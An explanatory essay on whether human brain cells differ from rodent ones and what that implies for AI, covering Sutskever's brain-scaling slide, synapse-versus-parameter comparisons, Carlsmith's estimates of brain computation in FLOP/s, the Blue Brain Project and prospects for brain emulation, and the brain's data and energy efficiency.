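- Evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the method is probably a collection of improvements that researchers will find gradually. Another commenter replied that this need not hold for someone copying the finished product. People improved the steam engine step by step, but a copy of a modern one may not run until its last part is in place.
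- Several quite different network designs perform about as well as the transformer, the standard design for language models. This suggests that scale matters more than any hidden trick. It might also mean that all of these designs lack the same thing.
- The cortex may already do roughly what language models do, which is to build a model of the world by making predictions. What the models lack might then be in older parts of the brain.
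- Even the correct method would need years of suitable experience, as a child does.

Byrnes answered the last of these by saying that bright people teach themselves a great deal, and that deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical language without one to copy. But these children had one another, and the Turkish children who invented signs at home did worse than hearing children on a reasoning task. Some learning from others therefore seems to matter even for people with normal brains.

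Byrnes's own work provides a basis for the idea that the important difference lies outside the cortex. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which provides the goals and rewards that determine what the learning subsystem learns. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), the neuroscientist likewise discussed how people learn so much from so little data, and how the genome could specify abstract rewards.

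It is also possible that the brain learns by a variant of a method engineers already use. Most artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Many scientists have thought since the late 1980s that brains cannot do this, but the textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* points to longstanding proposals for how they could. If one of these is correct, the cortex might still learn more efficiently than a language model, but because of differences in detail rather than an undiscovered method.

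Some investors are funding a search for the brain's "core algorithm". Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'* quotes a Wired report on a company that hopes to find it and build AI that needs a tiny fraction of today's computing power. The brain's low energy use is good evidence that more efficient systems are possible, but it does not show that the brain's efficiency comes from one algorithm, since its hardware is also very different from a computer's. Byrnes also relied partly on what language models could not do in 2025, and such evidence quickly goes out of date.

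### Sutskever's slide

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company that year, showed a graph of brain mass against body mass. Most mammals followed one line, while hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) followed a steeper one. According to a press report that Low (2024) reposted, Sutskever suggested that AI might likewise find a new pattern of scaling. He thought the existing approach was reaching its limits. It relied on pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of data before any more specific training.

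He had shown a similar graph in 2017 and offered a possible cause. He said that once our ancestors' main rivals were other hominids rather than lions, a slightly cleverer individual always had an advantage, so intelligence kept rising. The equivalent in AI is self-play, in which systems improve by competing against copies of themselves.

The slope in the graph does not measure how much ability a brain gains from its size. If brain mass follows a power law,

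brain = k × body^b, so log(brain) = log k + b × log(body),

then the slope on logarithmic axes is the exponent b. Suppose an early hominid weighed 35 kilograms and had a 450-gram brain, and a later one weighed 60 kilograms and had a 1,350-gram brain. The slope between them is

log(1,350/450) / log(60/35) ≈ 2.0.

If the later hominid had weighed only 45 kilograms with the same brain, the slope would have been 4.4. If its body had not grown at all, the slope would have been infinite. A steep slope therefore means that brains grew much more than bodies did, and a lighter body makes the slope steeper even if the number of neurons stays the same.

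The comparison with AI also fails because the graphs plot different things. A scaling law for language models relates performance to a resource, such as computation, whereas Sutskever's graph plots one size against another. The equivalent for brains would plot performance on some test against the number of neurons. It would require testing many species of hominid, and only one is still alive.

The cell counts suggest that hominids broke the usual relation between brain size and body size but kept the primate relation between brain size and number of neurons. Sutskever's graph shows a biological trend that changed. This is a reasonable source of inspiration, but it provides almost no evidence about whether AI has a better way to scale.

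### Why a parameter is not a synapse

People often compare brains with AI systems by matching synapses to parameters. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) begins by counting neurons and synapses for this purpose, but also notes that animals with tiny brains can behave flexibly in a complicated world. Based on the earlier figures, the human cortex has about 1,400 times as many synapses as GPT-3 had parameters. The ratio ranges from about 900 to 3,400, depending on the estimate of synapses per neuron.

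These ratios are a poor guide to ability. A mouse's cortex has about a thousandth as many neurons as a human's, with 12,000 inputs per cell, or roughly 200 billion synapses in total. That is close to GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 could write a passable essay, but it was useless for finding food or escaping from a cat, both of which a mouse can do.

Parameters and synapses also work differently. A parameter is a single number, which some networks use in many places, whereas a synapse belongs to one pair of cells. A synapse can fail to transmit, it can weaken or strengthen within a second, and its effect can depend on where it sits on the dendrite. Describing it fully would take several numbers, but many synapses may duplicate one another, so it is unclear whether a synapse should count, on average, as more or less than one parameter.

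An artificial neuron is not equivalent to a biological one. In a 2024 talk, Ilya Sutskever argued that a ten-layer network should be able to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, since a neuron has time to fire only about ten times in that period. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises him for treating the two kinds of neuron as equivalent. Beniaguev needed five to eight layers to imitate one rat neuron with a standard network. If each of the ten steps took that many layers, the network would need 50 to 80. Engineers can build networks that deep, so this changes the number of layers in Sutskever's argument more than its logic.

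### Why evolution is not training

When engineers train a network, they adjust its parameters directly. Evolution changes genes, which affect how a brain grows and learns, and the brain adjusts its own synapses during life. Training therefore resembles an animal's learning in some ways and evolution in others. A language model starts with random parameters, while a newborn's brain grows from genes shaped by millions of years of selection. This may be one reason people need much less data than language models do.

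Cannell tried to apply a result from AI training to the brain. In 2022 DeepMind found that, for a given amount of computation, language models do best with about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training data per parameter. If synapses were parameters, the human cortex would need

245 trillion × 20 ≈ 5 million billion tokens.

That is about 5 million tokens every second for a billion seconds, or 32 years. Cannell concluded that the brain is already too large for the amount of experience it gets, which would mean simply enlarging it further would bring little benefit.

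A reader doubted that the rule applies to brains and pointed out that nobody knows how many tokens correspond to a second of vision. The rule is also about how to spend a fixed computing budget. It implies that more data would have been a better use of the computation, but a larger network could still perform better than a smaller one. If Cannell were right, though, the argument from brain scaling would be weaker, since much of the human advantage would have to come from richer data rather than more neurons.

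### What success in AI says about brains

Cannell and Branwen also reasoned from machines to brains, seeing the success of large, simple networks as support for their view of the brain. That success is good evidence that a machine can gain many abilities through scale, and Cannell deserves credit for predicting this in an essay published five years before GPT-3. But it is weak evidence about whether human neurons are special, because even if human synapses have unusual properties, a machine could compensate for their absence with more units, more data or more electricity.

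Suppose someone thinks that the scaling view and the difference view are equally likely. They would expect large networks to succeed with a probability of 0.9 if the scaling view is right, and 0.7 if the difference view is right. After seeing the networks succeed, they should raise their confidence in the scaling view to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56 per cent.

The result would be more informative only if success were very unlikely under the difference view, and few defenders of that view have said that success is very unlikely.

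Resemblances between networks and brains are more direct evidence. Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?* reports that neuroscientists have used AI models to make much better models of areas of the cortex. This suggests that networks and brains arrive at similar ways of representing images or language. But they learn from the same images and language, so they could end up alike without learning by the same method or having similar parts. A resemblance to the human cortex supports the scaling view only if the networks resemble a monkey's cortex just as closely.

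### What a proven synaptic difference would change

If some property of human synapses or neurons accounted for a large part of human ability, the scaling view of the brain would be wrong, but the implications for AI would depend on which property it was.

| Possible source of human ability | What an engineer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Synapses that rarely fail | Nothing, since artificial connections already pass on every signal |
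| Dendrites that process inputs separately | Use several simple units in place of one |
| More interneurons that inhibit one another | Add units with those connections |
| Synapses that mature slowly | Change how quickly connections adjust over the course of training |
| An unknown rule for how synapses change with experience | Discover the rule |

The first four are easy to copy once someone has described them, and some may not need copying. Long short-term memory, a network design from the 1990s, already uses units that control whether other signals pass, which is one possible role of inhibition in the brain. If human ability came from properties like these, they would mainly affect how large an artificial network has to be. In the model by Peng and colleagues, human-like wiring reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 2.7. A difference of that size affects cost, but developers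 have often made up for larger ones by using more computers.

An unknown learning rule would matter much more. Without it, a machine might need impractical amounts of data or never acquire some abilities, no matter how large it was. Finding the rule might also bring the kind of sudden progress that Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect. Present methods are badly suited to finding it, because a person may take years to learn a skill, while a wiring map shows where synapses are at one moment and a slice of human tissue survives for days or weeks.

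Byrnes thinks the human cortex learns by largely the same method as a rat's, so comparing the two would not reveal that method. Researchers could prove that every human synapse follows the same rules as a rat's and still not know how either animal learns.

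## Arguments about brain computation and what machines need

People who estimate how powerful a computer must be to match a human brain usually start by counting synapses. They treat each signal that crosses a synapse as a small calculation and express the brain's speed in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second. If human synapses or neurons do more computation than this method assumes, the estimate is too low. The evidence from human tissue therefore seems directly relevant to how much computing power AI needs.

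### From synapses to operations per second

The usual method multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal.

Take the earlier figure of 245 trillion synapses for the human cortex. Suppose each synapse receives one signal a second, and each signal costs one operation because all it does is add a fixed amount to the receiving cell's voltage. The cortex then performs

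2.45 × 10^14 × 1 × 1 = 2.45 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

Many older estimates assumed that each neuron fires around 100 times per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, preferred 0.1 to 1, mainly because firing uses a lot of energy. He cites a calculation that cortical neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally does if they fired 1.8 times per second on average, and more than the whole body does at 13 times per second.

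For the cost of a signal, Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations. The higher figure leaves room for details such as the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in the whole brain, his range runs from

10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s to 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10 per cent. These were the judgements of a careful outsider trained in philosophy, and the 30 or more experts he consulted disagreed with one another. His figures also estimate how much computation would be enough, and a better design might need far less.

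In 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could already perform 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer could perform 4 × 10^17. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the main obstacles were software and the cost of training it. Open Philanthropy, which published his work, has since added a note that some of the content may be outdated.

More recently, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that simulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to between 2.6 × 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, near or above the top of Carlsmith's range. But reproducing the brain's activity may take more computation than matching its abilities, which is what Carlsmith estimated.

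Estimates differ mostly because people disagree about how much detail a computer must reproduce. The last three rows of this table come from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, as listed in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

| What the computer reproduces | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Each signal as a single addition (Carlsmith) | 10^13 to 10^15 |
| Each signal as 100 operations (Carlsmith) | 10^15 to 10^17 |
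| A network of spiking neurons | 10^18 |
| The electrical behaviour of each part of a cell | 10^22 |
| The chemistry inside each cell | 10^25 |

### What findings about synapses do to the estimate

Most of the differences between human and rodent synapses hardly change these figures. Counts of synapses per human neuron range from about 9,500 to 37,000, so the total varies by a factor of about four. The additional release sites that Molnár and colleagues found make human connections more reliable, and a reliable connection is easier to simulate than an unreliable one. Even simulating an unreliable connection only requires drawing a random number from a simple distribution. The larger network of interneurons adds connections, but each takes the same amount of computation to simulate as any other.

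Dendrites could matter more. Carlsmith compares two simple models of a neuron with 1,000 inputs. If the cell adds up its inputs and applies a threshold, at a cost of 10 operations, the total is 1,010. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each with a threshold of its own, the total is

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 operations,

or 11 per cent more. Each branch adds only 11 operations. In the simulations that Shapira and colleagues reviewed, a human cell had about 25 parts that could act independently and a rat cell 14. For a human cell with 15,000 inputs, 25 such parts would add 275 operations, or less than 2 per cent.

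This calculation assumes that the program processes every input at every step. If it processes only the signals that arrive, dendrites can account for most of the computation. A cell with 1,000 inputs that each receive one signal a second gets about one signal per millisecond, which takes one addition to process. Updating ten branches every millisecond would take about a hundred operations. A program that skipped inactive branches might avoid most of those operations, so the amount of computation dendrites add depends as much on how the program is written as on the neuron.

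### A deep network for every neuron

The largest increase comes from Beniaguev's work with Segev and London, in which a seven-layer network imitated one detailed model neuron. Carlsmith estimated that this network performs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If each of 100 billion neurons needed one, the brain would require

2 × 10^10 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s,

two million times his central estimate. This is probably too high even on its own terms. About four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small cells with only a handful of inputs. Counting only the 16.3 billion neurons of the cortex gives about 3 × 10^20. The Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, a later kind of artificial network, also imitated a cortical cell with far fewer adjustable numbers.

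Whatever the right figure is, it is no evidence that humans are special, because the imitated neuron was a rat's. A rat has roughly 200 million neurons, so by the same method its brain would require about 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The human brain comes out about 400 times as powerful, just as it would if every neuron cost a single operation. In general,

human total / rat total = 400 × k,

where k is the cost of an average human neuron divided by that of a rat neuron. A discovery that makes all neurons look more complex raises both totals and leaves the ratio alone. Only k bears on whether human neurons differ.

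Nobody has measured k. Aizenbud and colleagues used a network of the same size for both species, and its error was about twice as large for the human cells. This does not show how much larger a network would have to be to imitate a human cell equally well. If k were 2, the number of neurons would still account for about 90 per cent of the gap between the two totals on a logarithmic scale, which would fit the scaling view well. If k were 10, it would account for 72 per cent, and the properties of single neurons would be a substantial part of the explanation.

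### Imitating a cell and doing its work

Predicting what a system does can take far more computation than doing the same useful work. Carlsmith points out that although a supercomputer can forecast a hurricane's path, it doesn't follow that the hurricane can do whatever the supercomputer can. A network that imitates a neuron has to reproduce the timing of its spikes to the millisecond, even if the rest of the brain doesn't use that precision.

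A neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions shows how much less computation a program might need to do a cell's job than to model the cell in detail. The neuron's dendrites and cell body seem to carry out a few mathematical operations, including a multiplication and a logarithm, on signals about an approaching object. A full model would track the voltage in every branch, while a program could do the same mathematics in a few steps. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce a rhythm that drives its muscles, and a program could generate a similar rhythm without simulating any neurons. However, Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details help it change smoothly between modes, and that most models fail to reproduce this.

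These are small circuits with known functions. For most of the cortex, nobody knows what a given neuron does, so nobody can tell which details of its behaviour are useful. An alternative is to start from a part of the nervous system whose function is known. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs about 10^9 calculations per second to do the work of a retina, and scaled this up to 10^14 for a whole brain. Carlsmith gave such estimates less weight than those based on synapses, partly because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain.

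Energy use is another reason to treat 2 × 10^21 as the amount of computation needed to imitate the brain rather than the amount the brain performs. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and Carlsmith cites a calculation that the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 2 × 10^22 erasures per second. He also cites an estimate that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum. If that applied to everything the brain does, the limit would fall to between 2 × 10^14 and 2 × 10^17 erasures per second, at least ten thousand times below the deep-network figure. Carlsmith doesn't consider this kind of argument conclusive, but it makes it unlikely that neurons perform as many operations as the deep networks that imitate them.

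Beniaguev and his co-authors proposed testing a real cortical neuron's computing power directly by teaching it a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be much stronger evidence of computing power than showing that a neuron is hard to predict. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical it would work. AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, a copy of the Hebrew University's 2026 announcement, uses distinguishing cats from dogs as an example of the kind of computation a human neuron can perform, but the study measured only how hard the cells were to imitate.

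### Blue Brain

The details of a brain matter more for copying it than for matching its abilities. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. By their definition, a chatbot trained on someone's diary is a simulation, and it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out.

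The Blue Brain Project, the best-known attempt to build a brain from its parts, began in 2005 at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. Its founder, Henry Markram, planned to reconstruct a column of rat cortex in software and then scale it up, eventually to a human brain. In 2013 related goals became part of the European Union's Human Brain Project. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, its organisers expected €1 billion and received €607 million.

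Blue Brain's largest recent model covers 36 cubic millimetres of the rat's touch cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Without a wiring map to copy, its builders placed computer-generated neurons of 60 shapes at realistic densities, connected them where their branches came close together, and then removed connections until the number of synapses matched measurements. The model's spontaneous activity resembled a living rat's, and its responses to simulated whisker movements had realistic timing.

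The model has about 3,400 synapses per neuron, while Loomba and colleagues counted about 12,000 inputs per pyramidal cell in mice. Many of the missing inputs would come from outside the modelled area. The builders replaced the missing excitatory inputs with random currents at the cell body, so a large part of each cell's input bypasses the model's detailed dendrites.

The model also uses measurements from mice where rat data were missing, and measurements from adults where data on young rats were missing. This is a reasonable way to get a model running, but it assumes that the parts are interchangeable between species, so the model can't be used as evidence that they are.

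A match with recordings also doesn't prove that the model produces the activity in the same way the brain does, because many different combinations of settings can produce the same activity. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the crab's stomach circuit and found that very different settings gave similar rhythms. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac criticised Blue Brain for producing a brain that is realistically connected only in a statistical sense.

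The project ended in 2024. EPFL's *Blue Brain Project* describes its mission as completed, and EPFL's *Blue Brain at Neuroscience 2024* (2024) reports nearly 300 publications and an open platform of tools and data. But EPFL's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines success as overcoming most of the obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically. This was useful, and later mouse models drew on it, but it falls well short of the original ambition. Nobody has yet connected a detailed model of a rodent's brain to a simulated body and had it behave like a rodent, so the project never had a working model of a small brain to scale up.

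### From a mouse to a human

Emulation would be close if computing power were the only obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, would take about 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One modern chip is fast enough but has too little memory. A team led by Jianfeng Feng at Fudan University in Shanghai has simulated 86 billion simple neurons, the number in a human brain, with connections estimated from scans of Feng's brain. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, reports that the simulation used 14,012 graphics chips and ran 120 times slower than real time, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours to simulate. The simulated activity correlated moderately with Feng's brain scans.

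Having the human number of neurons is therefore not enough to produce human thought. A defender of the scaling view would agree, since that view also requires the right wiring and years of learning. Feng's model had neither. The model mainly shows that a computer can hold a network of this size, and that moving data between chips slows the computer down more than arithmetic does.

Mapping the wiring is much harder. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, for mapping a mouse's brain. Imaging would cost $200 to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes five years, and paying people to correct the software's mistakes would cost another $7 to $21 billion. Schons thinks better software could bring the total below $50 million per mouse. For a human brain, even 10 cents per neuron would come to $8.6 billion, and the images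 would fill about a billion terabytes or more, at least a small percentage of the world's storage.

Recording the activity of every neuron is harder still. Microscopes have recorded about a million neurons at once in a mouse, 1 to 2 per cent of the total, and they can't image far below the brain's surface. On current trends, Schons expects whole-brain recordings in mice to be decades away and thinks human ones may be impossible. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* describes mouse and human brains as raising "challenges beyond sheer scale".

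Even with a complete map of a brain's wiring, we would still need to learn what each neuron does with its inputs. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* distinguishes scanning a brain from knowing the rules by which its neurons compute and change, and emulating a brain requires both. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986, but no model yet behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

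For larger brains, Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning to predict what a neuron does from its structure and molecules. Researchers would train a predictive model on small animals or small pieces of tissue, where they can also measure what the neurons do, then apply it where they can't. Differences between human and mouse cells would cause the most errors at this step. A model trained on mice might make wrong predictions about a human layer 5 dendrite with fewer ion channels, or a human synapse that recovers faster. Even a difference too small to explain human intelligence could make the emulation behave wrongly. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the level of detail needed for a faithful emulation an open question, and would settle it first in worms, fish and flies.

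### Are cells simpler than minds?

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, the economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect brain emulation to be easier than it looks. Ordinary AI needs a substitute for nearly everything useful that a whole brain does, whereas an emulation only needs a substitute for what a brain cell does for the brain, which is to take in signals, change its state and send signals out. Much of a cell's machinery exists to keep it alive, and a model can ignore that. He adds that cells in the early stages of sight and hearing seem to do fairly simple jobs, as do most cells in other organs. He bets that brain cells will have simpler models than whole brains.

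Locust and crab neurons fit Hanson's argument, and Beniaguev's neuron fits it less well. Contrary to his argument, though, AI systems have advanced much faster than models of even the worm. This doesn't show that a mind is simpler than a cell. Hanson assumed that both ordinary AI and brain emulation require people to understand something well enough to build a replacement for it. Training removes much of that requirement for ordinary AI, because developers can use data and computation to produce software that nobody would know how to write. Emulation has far less data to learn from. AI developers can train on trillions of words of text, but researchers have measured both the wiring and the activity of very few pieces of brain tissue.

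Hanson could therefore be right about complexity and still wrong about which route would be quicker. A language model with hundreds of billions of parameters is also complex, even if the rule for each of its units fits on one line.

### Do machines lack a part that brains have?

When Helmstaedter announced his group's findings in June 2022, he said none of the main AI methods used networks of interneurons that inhibit one another. In the Max Planck Society announcement, he compared such a network to a room full of museum guards all silencing each other. Segev's group drew a similar lesson from single neurons. According to AlphaGalileo, their study may inspire AI whose units are themselves "computationally deep and powerful", unlike the highly simplified units of today's best systems.

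Both are fair descriptions of how AI differs from brains, but they don't show that AI needs the missing parts, because a machine may do the same job in a different way. Helmstaedter suggested that mutual inhibition lets a network retain information about recent events for longer. A transformer language model can use any part of the earlier text available to it, so it doesn't depend on activity that fades. Similarly, a few simple units can replace a neuron with several active branches.

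Systems built from simple units had also become very capable by 2025, and they have improved since. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, which requires full written proofs. That score was enough for a gold medal. That October, Schons judged that large language models had already surpassed people in many cognitive tasks.

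This is strong evidence that writing difficult proofs and many other mental tasks require neither active dendrites nor a large network of interneurons, but it is not evidence that human brains could work without them. The anaesthetic ketamine blocks NMDA receptors, and even low doses disturb people's memory and perception. A language model has no NMDA receptors but can still recall information from text it has processed. People depend on these receptors for abilities that a machine can have without them, and the same could be true of anything that turns out to be special about human synapses.

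Richer units might still be worth building if they made AI cheaper or quicker to train. Researchers could test this by giving two networks the same data and the same total computation, one with a few complex units and the other with many simple ones. A unit that replaces ten simple ones but needs ten times as much computation as each of them saves no computation.

### The brain's economy of data and energy

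Defenders of brain-like AI can reply that machines needed enormous amounts of data and electricity to gain these abilities. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of 20, a thousandth of GPT-3's total. Even a person who read 250 words a minute without ever sleeping would read only about 10 billion words in 80 years.

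The comparison leaves out everything a child learns by looking, touching and trying things, and GPT-3 learned something about far more subjects than any person does. But a thousandfold difference still suggests that brains learn language more efficiently than GPT-3 did. Whether that efficiency comes from complicated neurons is much less clear. Chimpanzees also have pyramidal cells with active dendrites and NMDA receptors, but they needed about eleven times as many trials as young children in the odd-one-out task, so having biological neurons is evidently not enough to learn as quickly as a child.

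The energy gap is also large. Herculano-Houzel's figure of 516 kilocalories a day for a human brain is equivalent to 25 watts, or about 4,400 kilowatt-hours over 20 years. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. The $10,000 chip in Carlsmith's comparison draws about 300 watts, so even at full speed the training would have used

3.1 × 10^23 / 10^14 × 300 watts ≈ 9.3 × 10^11 joules,

or some 260,000 kilowatt-hours. That is about 60 times the brain's 20-year total, and chips in practice run well below full speed. On the other hand, millions of people can use a model once someone has trained it, while every human brain has to learn for itself.

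The gap in energy use between the brain and machines depends on how much computation the brain does. An H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second on 700 watts.

| If matching a brain takes | H100 chips would draw | Compared with the brain's 25 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 3.5 watts | a seventh |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 350 watts | 14 times |
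| 10^17 FLOP/s | 35,000 watts | 1,400 times |
| 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 700 million watts | 28 million times |

People who cite the brain's efficiency as proof that AI needs better units are therefore assuming one of the higher estimates of the brain's computation, because at the bottom of Carlsmith's range the chip would already be more efficient than the brain.

The brain probably also saves energy by storing memories in the same synapses that process its signals, whereas a computer uses much of its time and energy moving numbers between memory and processor. Engineers could copy the brain's arrangement without copying dendrites or interneurons. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a neuron uses about the same amount of energy in every species, so a human brain is no more energy-efficient for its number of neurons than a rat's.
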